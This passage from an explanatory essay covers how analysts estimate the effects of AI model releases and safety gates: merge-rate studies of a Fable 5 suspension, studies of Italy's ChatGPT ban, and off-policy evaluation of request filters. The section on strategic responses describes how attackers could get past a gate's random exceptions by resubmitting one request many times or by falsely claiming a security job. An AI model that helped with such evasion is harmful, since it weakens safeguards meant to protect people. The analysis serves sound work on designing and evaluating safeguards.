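| 2 to 15 July, available again | 26.9% | 90.5% |

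The merge rate fell when these developers lost Fable 5, and it fell again when they got it back. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the model raised the merge rate in June and lowered it in July.

Hua's model gives each developer and each calendar day its own baseline, then estimates how far the affected group departed from those baselines in each period. The group's estimated seven-day merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, on average, in the two periods with Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are compatible with a small fall, no effect or a modest rise.

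For a placebo test, Hua compared the weeks before the release with the suspension, since nobody had Fable 5 in either period. The difference was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1, which is statistically compatible with zero but larger in magnitude than the effect Hua was trying to measure. The affected group's merge rate may have been drifting upwards relative to the comparison group's, which would understate Fable 5's effect in June and overstate it in July. The estimates fit this pattern, at about 0.7 points for June and 2.2 for July, although developers used Fable 5 three times as much in June. The two biases roughly cancel in the average, which rose only to 1.6 points when Hua allowed for a steady trend.

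Parallel trends clearly failed for the number of pull requests. Affected developers opened an average of 4.8 a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension, while a sample of the comparison group went from 6.5 to 4.1. Difference-in-differences gives

(5.0 − 4.8) − (4.1 − 6.5) = 2.6

extra pull requests a day, although Fable 5 was unavailable in both periods. Hua links the comparison group's fall to the way those developers were sampled, and does not rely on this comparison.

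### Why the result does not show that Fable 5 was useless

About 92 percent of the affected group's pull requests were merged during the suspension, so even a perfect model could have raised the merge rate by at most 8 points. The top of Hua's interval was 4.3 points, so the study cannot rule out that Fable 5 prevented about half of the remaining failures. Hua also looked at the rate of merging within one hour, which had more room to rise. The estimated effect was zero, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

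The merge rate is also a poor measure of quality or effort. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. The typical pull request was open for less than half an hour. A merge therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied. If a programmer spent ten minutes correcting code from Fable 5 and two hours correcting code from Opus 4.8, then merged both, the merge rate would be the same for both models.

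Opus 4.8 was also a close substitute. It scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, compared with 80.0 percent for Fable 5. Among the affected group's pull requests that credited Claude during the suspension, 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. The study therefore compares two strong models and cannot show what programmers would lose with no AI. Hua suspects that the older model could already do most of the jobs people give to AI. The two products also overlapped, because Fable 5's safeguards sent about one in five runs of another programming test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, to Opus 4.8.

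The records show less about users who left Claude. The share of the affected group's pull requests that credited any Claude model fell from 16.5 percent in the three days after the release to 6.7 percent during the suspension, the same as before the release. Some developers may have moved to another company's model, worked without AI or stopped adding the credit line. An analyst would need to know which of these happened to estimate how users switch, as in the three-option example in the previous section.

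In three days, users had little time to learn what Fable 5 did well, let alone plan larger projects around it. Fable 5 was also more restricted when it returned in July. Anthropic had added a safeguard that flagged more harmless programming requests, and subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and needed credits after that.

Hua adjusts for this uneven use. Across the two periods with access, the share of pull requests naming Fable 5 was on average 54 points higher than during the suspension. Dividing by that share gives an effect per pull request that used the model:

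1.4 / 0.54 ≈ 2.7 points

The interval also widens, to between −2.6 and +8.0. The calculation assumes that access affects merging only through the pull requests that use Fable 5. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, developers lost time switching tools.

The sample is also limited. Only about 1 percent of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and the main estimate covers only about 7 percent of the affected developers' work. When Hua included all their pull requests, the effect was 0.5 points, but so few of these named Fable 5 that even a useful model would have barely changed the average. Giving each developer equal weight in this larger sample raised the estimate to 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.1. This was the only statistically significant result among the many versions Hua tried, so it is weak evidence that Fable 5 helped, though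 it suggests that the typical developer may have gained more than the busiest ones.

Hua also studied five other model upgrades in 2026, when 1,208 developers chose to move to a newer model. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This estimate is much more precise, but the merge rate again had little room to rise, since these developers had already merged 95 percent of their pull requests in the week before upgrading. The paper's title is therefore too strong. Hua has good evidence that better models did not noticeably raise merge rates, but merge rates are a poor measure of how much work people got done.

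### Three studies of Italy's ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. ChatGPT was then four months old and had few substitutes. Some programmers still had GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly completed code as they typed.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which appeared within three weeks of the ban, reported that Italian developers' software releases fell by around 50 percent for two business days, relative to those of developers in Austria and France. A release is a finished version of software that others can download. On an average day, 2.4 percent of developers published one, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 points. The fall appeared only among people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. The sample had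 about 960 such Italians, so the estimate amounts to roughly 23 fewer developers publishing releases over the two days, counting each developer once per day. Its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of about 9 percent to one of about 91 percent. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

Italians also looked for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Over the week, about 9 percent more people used Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymous network. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers published less because they were busy restoring their access. If so, the drop in output reflects the disruption more than the value of ChatGPT.

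A year later, they replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a very different conclusion. They followed 36,358 developers and added Spain to the comparison group. For each of the four workdays before the ban and the four after it, they recorded whether a developer had produced any output, such as saving a change to a project or closing a pull request. They found no significant effect overall. Among the less experienced half, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4 percent. These developers apparently did better without ChatGPT, possibly because they had been losing time to errors in its answers that they could not spot.

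This finding is also fragile. A placebo test in the week before Easter 2022, before ChatGPT existed, gave an imprecise rise of 1.6 points for the same type of developer, almost as large as the supposed effect of the ban. The overall rise is 1.2 points and highly significant when the model doesn't include separate trends for Italian and other developers, but with separate trends it is 0.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Eight days of data are too few to distinguish a gradual trend from a sudden jump.

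Kreitmeir and Raschky also report that the quality of less experienced developers' work improved, based on a rise in the share of their pull requests that was merged. This measure seems to reflect activity more than quality, because its average, 2.6 percent, is almost the same as the share of days on which they merged anything at all.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, covered a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They started with 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, and matched Italians with similar developers in the other two countries. They measured productivity by adding up new projects, pull requests and commits (saved changes to code). Productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, with an interval of roughly 2 to 10 percent, then returned to its earlier level. They describe this as a 6.4 percent gain from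 access, although reversing a 6.4 percent fall would take a 6.8 percent rise. Productivity fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of developers.

### Why the answers differ

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Two business days before and after | Published a release that day | Down about 50%, for people with a listed organisation |
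| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Four workdays before and after | Produced any output that day | Unclear overall; up about 8% for less experienced developers |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | Eight weeks before, four weeks during | Number of commits, pull requests and new projects | Down 6.4% overall; down 15.2% for novices |

The 50 percent figure is so large partly because releases are rare. A drop of 1.2 percentage points halves the rate of something that happens on 2.4 percent of days, but it would reduce the rate of something that happens on 23 percent of days by only 5 percent. Developers can also postpone a release for two days while continuing to write code.

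The other two studies are harder to reconcile, because they disagree about the direction of the effect on beginners. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to their longer period, since four days may miss effects that take time to appear. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because their own weekly estimates show an overall fall of 7.9 percent in the first week of the ban, the same week in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall and a rise among the less experienced.

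The studies measure output differently, which could produce opposite results from the same behaviour. Suppose that one of ten developers makes 50 commits in a week, three make one each and six make none. During a ban, the busy developer drops to 40, and two of the inactive ones make one commit each. The share of developers who produce something rises from 40 to 60 percent, while total commits fall by 15 percent, from 53 to 45. The 2024 study mainly measures that share. Bonabi and colleagues' method gives more weight to totals, and commits make up about 90 percent of their measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky also repeated their analysis with counts, and output still rose among the less experienced, but they used logarithms, which reduce the influence of very active developers. In the example above, the average logarithm of one plus the number of commits also rises.

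The unit of measurement also matters. A programmer who pastes in code from ChatGPT might save small changes often, then save the same amount of work in fewer, larger steps without it, so commits would fall even if progress did not. The studies also define beginners differently, use different countries for comparison and measure the change from different starting points, either the previous four workdays or the previous eight weeks. Running both methods on the same developers and dates could test these explanations.

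Neither study measured how many Italians stopped using ChatGPT. If a third of its users had kept access, a 6.4 percent fall would imply a loss of about 9.6 percent for those who were cut off, provided that getting around the ban took no time. Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying only the first week, when they expected few people to have found a way around the ban. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data show the largest jump on the first working day, so this check is weaker than it seems.

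Bonabi and colleagues also asked whether people had switched to Copilot. Productivity fell by 5.2 percent in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in others. They read these results as similar. The difference may well be due to chance, but switching would also produce a smaller drop in the supported languages.

### What a short loss leaves out

These events identify the average effect of a short, unexpected loss on people who already had access. The public's loss from a six-month defender-first window could be larger or smaller. People who never had a model avoid the disruption of losing it. That disruption may have been substantial in Italy, where Bonabi and colleagues report that novices had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. But people who wait six months miss the chance to learn what the model can do and build new products with it.

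Users would also respond differently to a rule they expected to last. On the day of the US order, Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible. A company that believed this had little reason to rewrite its software for another supplier. Even the 6.4 percent estimate applies to ChatGPT in 2023, when most users had no good alternative, so analysts would need more evidence before applying it elsewhere.

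Difference-in-differences also removes anything that affects both groups equally. If the suspension convinced programmers everywhere that American models were unreliable, people in Hua's affected and comparison groups might both have started to look for alternatives. The estimate would not change, even if this loss of trust was the most important effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that such a loss did occur. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the release as a response, but Z.ai could not have trained the model in a day, so the order can have affected only its timing and marketing. They also point to the growing use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access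 to many models, but that growth began in late 2024, long before the suspension.

Anthropic also adapted, using the suspension to train the new safeguard, which in over 99 percent of cases blocks the technique that Amazon's researchers found. This may have been one of the order's main benefits, but in a study of merge rates it appears only as a complication in the July data. On 20 July, Anthropic changed the terms of access again by making Fable 5 a permanent part of its more expensive subscriptions. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and perhaps Kimi K3. Under a longer restriction, such reactions by the developer and its rivals could matter more than users' immediate losses.

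The studies provide even less evidence about the harms that a restriction is supposed to prevent. If criminals would have used Fable 5 in two major attacks a year, the chance of no such attack in any 19-day period would be about 90 percent, so a suspension that stopped every attack would usually look the same as one that stopped none. Attackers also had only three days to learn to use the model before the suspension. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, said that weaker models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. If that is right, the suspension did little to keep this capability from attackers.

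Defenders also lost access, because the order covered Mythos 5. After the government gave approval on 26 June, Anthropic restored the model to some US organisations while other partners waited. An analyst could compare how quickly the two groups repaired software before, during and after this gap. The government chose who got access first, which could bias the comparison, and a few days may be too short to see much. But repair speed would be closer to what a defender-first window is meant to change than the merge rate of ordinary pull requests.

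## Evaluating a deployment rule from logged decisions

After releasing a model, a developer still has to decide which users and requests it will serve. Fable 5's safeguards, which pass risky requests to a weaker model, are one such deployment rule. A hospital also uses a deployment rule when it lets an AI system read some scans but not others. These rules can produce thousands of decisions a day, so analysts often have far more data about them than about releases.

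Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under an old rule to estimate how a new one would perform. As with releases, each record includes only one of the two potential outcomes.

### Outcomes with and without the AI

In their cancer example, Lehner and Yeo sort patients by what a clinician would conclude with the AI and without it. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have cancer:

| | Found without the AI | Missed without the AI |
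|---|---|---|
| Found with the AI | 135 | 25 |
| Missed with the AI | 10 | 30 |

Clinicians find 160 cancers with the AI and 145 without it. A hospital could estimate these totals by giving the AI to one group of clinicians and not to a similar group. It could not fill in the four cells this way, because a clinician who has seen the AI's reading cannot forget it. The totals are consistent with any number from 0 to 40 for cancers missed because of the AI. A court would need the cells to decide whether the AI harmed a particular patient, but an analyst who wants the average effect would not, because the net gain is 15 cancers in every case.

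How an institution uses an AI system also determines which outcomes the institution can observe. Lehner and Yeo discuss COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Suppose a new algorithm replaces COMPAS and parole boards always follow the new one.

| New algorithm | COMPAS | What the board can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Parole | Parole | Whether the person commits a serious crime |
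| Parole | No parole | Whether the person commits a serious crime |
| No parole | Parole | Nothing, because the person stays in prison |
| No parole | No parole | Nothing, because the person stays in prison |

The third row contains both people whom the new algorithm stops from committing crimes and harmless people it keeps in prison, and nobody can tell which are which. Lehner and Yeo expect the publicity to be one-sided, because journalists will find crimes by people whom COMPAS would have kept in prison. An analyst could partly correct this imbalance by running COMPAS on everyone the board released and counting the people it would have kept in prison who committed no crime, but could not find out what the people in the third row would have done if released.

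If boards saw both recommendations and sometimes followed COMPAS, some outcomes in the third row would become visible. This would make the publicity fairer but would not be enough for an unbiased estimate, because boards would probably release the people who seemed safest.

The analyst also needs to know what the institution would do without the AI. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang. Without a risk algorithm, a judge would rely on personal discretion, and a housing office might rank applicants by broad categories of need. Other reforms often take effect at the same time as the algorithm. Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessments, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools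 are hard to separate from those of wider changes in prosecution.

### Estimating from random exceptions

A developer can obtain some of the missing outcomes by making random exceptions to its rule. Suppose that an automatic gate flags 1,000 requests in a month, gives each one an independent 5 percent chance of going through, and blocks the rest. It allows 50, and 2 of these cause harm. Each allowed request represents 20 flagged ones, so allowing all 1,000 would have caused about 2 × 20 = 40 harms.

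The same reasoning works for any new rule. Let x describe a request, a the decision to allow or block it, and r the result, which is 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The old rule makes decision a with probability μ(a|x), and the new rule makes it with probability ν(a|x). Under the new rule, the expected harm from a request of type x is

Σ ν(a|x) × E[r | x, a]

where the sum runs over the possible decisions. Multiplying and dividing by μ gives

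Σ μ(a|x) × [ν(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × E[r | x, a]

This is an average over the old rule's decisions, with each result weighted by ν/μ. The analyst can therefore estimate it from n old records:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ν(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × r

This is the inverse-probability estimator. In the example, the new rule allows everything, so each allowed request has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and each blocked request has a weight of 0. The estimate is 40/1,000, or 0.04 harms per flagged request. The calculation requires overlap, meaning that for each kind of case, the old rule must sometimes have made the decision that the new rule would make.

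The figure of 40 is very uncertain because it is based on only two harmful requests. A 95 percent interval for the true number runs from 6 to 141. Even if none of the allowed requests had caused harm, the analyst could have ruled out only totals above 58 at 95 percent confidence.

Rare disasters are an even bigger problem. If exactly one of the 1,000 requests would lead to a catastrophe, the estimated number of catastrophes will be 0 in 95 percent of months and 20 in the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but in most months people relying on it would see no sign of danger.

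More exceptions would make the estimate more precise. If the gate allowed half of the flagged requests, the standard error would fall from about 28 to 6, but the expected number of harms during the test would rise from 2 to 20.

Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes how the payments company Stripe has used random exceptions to evaluate its fraud detection. In the paper's illustration, the system flags 100,000 payments but lets 5 percent of them through. Of those 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 fraudulent payments among all those flagged. The exception rate is the same as in the AI example, but the margin of error for this estimate is only about 3 percent because there are so many fraudulent payments.

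Stripe can also make more exceptions where they are most useful, by giving a payment that barely exceeds the blocking threshold a much higher chance of going through than one that is almost certainly fraudulent. The analyst then weights each payment by the inverse of its chance of going through, so a payment with a 20 percent chance gets a weight of 5. The analyst can use the same records to estimate how a higher or lower threshold would perform.

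Manapat compares the cost of exceptions to a monthly budget for deliberately accepting fraud. An AI developer could set a similar budget for spam, but would probably not let through requests for help with a biological weapon.

### Adding a model of harm

The direct method uses a statistical model to predict the result of each decision, then averages the predictions for the decisions the new rule would make. It can give a precise estimate even when the gate allows few flagged requests. But if the model was trained mainly on ordinary requests, its predictions for flagged ones may be badly wrong.

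Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two methods. Their estimator starts with the model's predictions and uses the observed results to correct them:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ { m(x, ν) + [ν(a|x) / μ(a|x)] × [r − m(x, a)] }

where m(x, a) is the predicted result of decision a and m(x, ν) is the average prediction under the new rule.

Suppose that the model predicts 30 harms if the gate allows all 1,000 flagged requests. For the 50 that the gate actually allowed, it predicts 1.8 harms, and there were 2. The doubly robust estimate is

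30 + 20 × (2 − 1.8) = 34

This is lower than 40 because, according to the model, the 50 allowed requests happened to be riskier than average.

The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are correct. A developer that chooses and records its own exception rates knows the probabilities, so even a poor model of harm will not bias the result.

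But a poor model will not make the estimate much more precise. If 40 of the 1,000 requests are harmful and the model gives every request a 4 percent risk, the standard error falls only from 27.6 to 27.0. If the model can instead identify a group of 80 requests that contains all 40 harmful ones, the standard error falls to 19.5.

### When the gate makes no exceptions

A gate that always blocks flagged requests has no overlap with a rule that would allow them. The weight ν/μ would require dividing by zero, and the rule's value can't be identified from the gate's logs, however many records they contain.

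The analyst can still calculate a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the value of a new rule into a part that can be determined from the records and a part that cannot. Suppose a gate allowed 9,000 requests, of which 9 caused harm, and blocked 1,000. Each blocked request would have caused either 0 harms or 1, so allowing everything would have caused between 9 and 1,009 harms. Such bounds are associated with the economist Charles Manski. They require almost no assumptions, but are often too wide to settle a decision.

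Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. In symbols, for a blocked request x and an allowed request x′,

harm rate at x ≤ harm rate at x′ + L × distance between x and x′

where L limits how quickly the harm rate can change. Suppose that the gate gives each request a risk score and blocks those above 50. The harm rate at 50 is 1 percent, and the blocked requests have scores spread evenly between 50 and 70. If the harm rate can change by at most half a percentage point per point of score, the blocked requests would have caused at most 60 harms. If it can change by a full percentage point, the maximum is 110.

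We cannot tell from the records which value of L is right for the blocked requests. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how the answer changes. Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Smoothness would be a particularly bad assumption if the developer had set the threshold at 50 because requests above it are for something much more dangerous.

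### A safe rule for pretrial decisions

A policymaker may have to choose a rule even when the data give only a range. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, propose choosing the rule that does best in the worst case relative to the status quo:

choose π to maximise the minimum over m of [V(π, m) − V(status quo)]

where π is a candidate rule, V is its value, and m is any model of outcomes that fits both the data and the analyst's assumptions. Keeping the old rule always scores 0. The method therefore recommends a change only if the new rule would do at least as well under every model the analyst considers possible.

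They applied this to a risk assessment used in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must pay cash bail to be released before trial. The assessment flags anyone with at least 4 points as being at higher risk of violent crime. For example, it would flag a 25-year-old arrested for a violent offence (2 points) who has another pending charge (1 point) and an earlier non-violent conviction (1 point).

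The data came from a randomised trith with 1,891 cases and a single judge. The judge saw the assessment in 948 cases, chosen at random. New violent criminal activity followed in 109 of the 1,891 cases. But the trial did not randomise the flag itself. Everyone with 4 points had a flag and nobody with 3 did, so the data had no overlap for evaluating a rule with a different threshold.

To extrapolate, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed limits on how much the assessment's effect could change from one point total to the next. They then looked for safe changes at 80 percent confidence.

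| Part of the assessment | Safe rule |
|---|---|
| Threshold for the flag | Raise it from 4 points to 6 if a violent crime costs between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag; otherwise keep it at 4 |
| Points for each risk factor | Change them if a violent crime costs less than about 5 times as much as a flag; otherwise keep them |
| Points, when the cost falls on the judge's bail decisions instead of the flag | Keep them |
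| Table that recommends cash bail or release without it | Keep it, unless a violent crime costs about as little as recommending bail |

Raising the threshold to 6 would remove 95 percent of the flags. But the case for it depends on how bad a violent crime is relative to a flag, a ratio the researchers varied but did not measure. Many people would say a violent crime is more than 11 times as bad, in which case the safe rule is to change nothing. A flag also matters mainly through the judge's decision, and showing judges the assessment had little effect on them or on arrested people, so the data could not establish that a different version would be better.

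The same method could help an AI developer decide how far to loosen a gate. In the risk-score example, at most 60 of the 1,000 blocked requests would cause harm if the half-point limit is correct. Allowing all of them is safe if the damage from one harm is less than about 16 times the benefit of a harmless request, since 940/60 ≈ 16. Allowing only those with scores between 50 and 52 would be safe if the damage were up to about 66 times the benefit. A small step is therefore safe under less favourable assumptions than a large one, and the developer can learn from its results before taking another.

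Caution can also limit the gains. In one of Ben-Michael and colleagues' constructed examples, the safe rule improves welfare by 2.5 percent, while the best possible rule would improve it by 4.2 percent. The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so a safe rule could still make some groups worse off.

### When people respond to the gate

The calculations so far assume that users will send the same requests under the new rule, and the estimates can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose that users can state their occupation, but the gate's decision does not depend on it. Of 1,000 flagged requests, 200 come from people who say they work in computer security, and 2 of these are harmful. The developer considers allowing all requests from such people and estimates from the records that this would cause 2 harms. Once users learn about the rule, another 100 requests include the same claim, 30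 of them from attackers, so the rule causes 32 harms.

Random exceptions would not have prevented this error, because they can show how dangerous the original 200 requests were but not who will make the claim once it benefits them.

Attackers could also exploit the exceptions. If the gate randomizes each request separately, someone who submits the same request 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting it through at least once. Randomizing once per account would help, although an attacker could open more accounts.

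Strategic behaviour, such as criminals adapting to a fraud model, does not explain every change in performance. Manapat describes a fraud model that looked much worse when retrained a year later, mainly because the first model had blocked much of the fraud and so removed it from the new training data.

Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, study how to predict the changes people make in response to a decision rule, using bank loans as their main example. If a bank publishes its lending rule, people can change their finances before they apply, and the bank sees only their finances after the change. Two applicants who started in very different positions may then look identical. In the paper's approach, the bank instead records each original application, gives rejected applicants a personal list of changes that would improve their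 chances, and records which change, if any, they make before reapplying.

In the model, an applicant chooses the option with the highest value of

chance of approval − α × difficulty of the change

where α measures how much the applicant minds the effort. Suppose that an applicant has a 30 percent chance of approval with no change. Paying off a small debt has a difficulty of 1 and raises the chance to 50 percent, while paying off a large one has a difficulty of 4 and raises it to 80 percent. The applicant will pay off the large debt if α is below 0.1, the small one if α is between 0.1 and 0.2, and neither if α is higher.

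The bank can therefore infer a range for α from each choice. With enough applicants, it can estimate how α varies and predict responses to a new rule. For example, if paying off the small debt now gave a 60 percent chance, someone with an α of 0.25 would pay it off instead of doing nothing. Vo and colleagues include these predicted responses in a doubly robust estimator.

The method relies on several assumptions:

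- The bank knows how difficult each change is, and the relative difficulties are the same for everyone.
- α follows a log-normal distribution, whose average can depend on the original application.
- Applicants choose only from the listed changes or make no change.
- Unobserved influences on the outcome, such as a later job loss, are unrelated to what applicants present.

The last assumption is the hardest to defend for an AI gate. A borrower who pays off a debt may become a safer customer, but an attacker who falsely claims a security job remains just as dangerous. The method would treat the attacker like any real security worker with the same application. Attackers could also learn what to claim from a list of recommended changes.

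Vo and colleagues tested the method only on simulated behaviour. In one test, they used a public set of 1,000 German credit records to generate 200,000 more, then simulated how applicants would respond. The method's estimates approached the true value as the sample grew, but estimates made with the wrong values for α did not.

They also added 1,000 applicants who sometimes made changes that were not on the list. The resulting bias shrank as the sample grew, because the number of these applicants stayed at 1,000 and their share of the sample fell. If their share had stayed fixed, more data might not have removed the bias.

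### When one decision affects other users

Standard estimators also ignore spillovers between people. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (Guo, Jordan and Zhou) gives the example of job training. Some trained workers may get jobs that other people would otherwise have had, so the average benefit to trained workers can exceed the benefit to the whole labour market.

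Limited capacity can cause the same problem for an AI gate. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 flagged requests are dangerous, and that human reviewers can check 100 requests a month and stop 80 percent of the dangerous ones they check. If the gate allows 5 percent of flagged requests as exceptions, the reviewers can check all 50. About 10 of these are dangerous, so the reviewers stop 8 and 2 cause harm. The inverse-probability estimate for allowing everything is 2/0.05 = 40 harmful requests, as before.

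If the gate allows all 1,000 requests, the reviewers can still check only 100. Those 100 include about 20 dangerous requests, and the reviewers stop 16 of them. The other 184 dangerous requests cause harm, so the estimate of 40 is far too low, even though the exceptions were random and the developer knew their probabilities.

Guo and colleagues handle such problems by estimating how a rule affects each individual, then solving for the final allocation, such as which drivers a ride-sharing company matches with which passengers. This approach adds another source of error. Suppose two routes both cost $10, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be $8 or $12. A company that always picks the route with the lower estimate will expect to pay $9 on average but will actually pay $10. Guo and colleagues develop a correction for this bias, but the analyst still has to know how the allocation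 works.

A developer could also randomise whole groups, as economists have done with job training. It could vary the exception rate between months and see whether harm per allowed request rises when reviewers are busy. This would reveal less about effects that spread beyond the month or the developer's own users, including users moving to rival models. For example, one user might receive working attack code through an exception in March and share it with hundreds of others in April.

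## How results depend on the regime in place

In the example with human reviewers, a looser gate made each dangerous request more likely to cause harm because the reviewers ran out of time. The effect of releasing a model can also depend on the surrounding rules, even if the analyst knows every structural parameter and none of them changes. This differs from the Lucas critique, which concerns relationships that shift when people adjust to a new rule. A release's effects vary with the rules partly because the authorities may respond to it by changing other rules.

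### A model that matters although nobody uses it

In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this kind of response in simple economic games. They used GLEE, a public benchmark in which 13 language models from six companies had played 80,100 games against each other under 1,320 configurations. In the bargaining games, two models divide a sum of money. In the negotiation games, they haggle over a price, and in the persuasion games, a seller tries to convince a buyer that a product is good.

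Shapira and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each pick one of the available models to play for them. A regulator picks the rules, such as whether the models can exchange messages, how many rounds they have, and what each side knows about the other. There are eight possible sets of rules for bargaining. For each set of rules and each pair of models, the recorded games show the average payoffs. Shapira and colleagues use these to find the equilibrium choices of Alice and Bob under every set of rules, then assume that the regulator adopts the rules with the fairest or most efficient result. In bargaining,

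fairness = 1 − 4(p − 0.5)²

where p is Alice's share of the money. An equal split scores 1, a 60:40 split scores 0.96, and a failure to agree scores 0. Payoffs also shrink with every round of delay.

To simulate a release, Shapira and colleagues add one model to the available set and solve everything again. The payoffs for each pair of models under each set of rules stay the same. In their main example, Alice and Bob can at first choose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two Llama models. Then Gemini 1.5 Pro becomes available.

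| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Fairness | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After it, under the old rules | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.976 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| After it, under the new rules | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.990 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, neither side knew how costly delay was for the other. If the regulator kept those rules, Alice would switch to Gemini 1.5 Pro and fairness would fall. The regulator therefore makes both sides' costs of delay known, which raises fairness to 0.990. Under the new rules, neither Alice nor Bob wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, but its release still leaves Alice better off and Bob worse off. Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect.

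Bob loses 0.10 from the release if the rules stay the same and 0.04 if the regulator reacts. An analyst who held the rules fixed would overstate Bob's loss and slightly understate Alice's gain. An analyst who judged the release by how much people used the model would wrongly conclude that it had no effect, because the usage logs would be empty. Something similar could happen if a government introduced identity checks for all AI services because of an open-weight model that attackers then ignored.

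### How common the effect is

Shapira and colleagues simulated 53,079 releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's two goals, efficiency and fairness. The earlier rules were no longer the best available after 43 to 53 percent of releases. Releases often moved Alice's and Bob's payoffs in opposite directions, and in up to about 30 percent of those cases the rules had changed and neither of them used the new model. New models often improved outcomes when the regulator's goal was efficiency, but frequently worsened them when it was fairness.

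When Shapira and colleagues gave the regulator the power to ban a model, the effect became more common, even though a regulator might hope a ban would prevent it.

| Game and regulator's goal | No power to ban | Power to ban one model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, fairness | 25.0% | 40.6% |
| Negotiation, fairness | 12.8% | 23.3% |
| Persuasion, efficiency | 18.3% | 35.7% |

This is surprising, because in the main example the regulator could ban Gemini 1.5 Pro, keep the old rules and return fairness to 1.000. But a regulator that can ban only one model may have already used its ban. Suppose one set of rules is the fairest, but only if nobody uses model X or model Y. Before Y exists, the regulator bans X and adopts those rules. Once Y is available, it cannot ban both, so it falls back on its second-best rules, under which Y may go unused. Without the power to ban, it would have had the second-best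 rules all along because of X, and the release of Y would have changed nothing. With enough bans it could remove both models, and in the study the effect does become rarer when the regulator can ban many models.

In this model, the power to ban makes the outcome more sensitive to what developers release. It doesn't make the market less fair, because the regulator can always choose to ban nothing. The percentages are shares of the cases in which payoffs moved in opposite directions, so part of the rise could come from a drop in the number of other such cases.

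The figure of 43 to 53 percent includes cases where a release made the existing rules only slightly worse than the best alternative, so it is less alarming than it sounds. In the main example, keeping the old rules would have reduced fairness by 0.014 compared with the best alternative. Some of the changes in which rules rank first may also be noise, because each combination of two models and one set of rules has fewer than 20 games on average, and a small error in an average payoff can change the ranking. All 53,079 releases use the same 13 models, the newest from early 2025, so the large number of releases gives little assurance that other models would produce similar results.

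The study also has only two players, and its regulator knows every payoff and changes the rules immediately. In a market with thousands of firms, one firm's choice of model would rarely prompt a regulator to act, though a popular new model could change many firms' choices together. Real regulators may take years to respond, and in the meantime the outcome would be closer to the middle row of the first table, where Bob does worst. Shapira and colleagues don't model developers' decisions about what to release. They show that a release could shift the rules in someone's favour, but not that any company would release a model for that purpose. They present the results as evidence from a controlled test, not as a measurement of any real market.

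### Carrying an estimate from one regime to another

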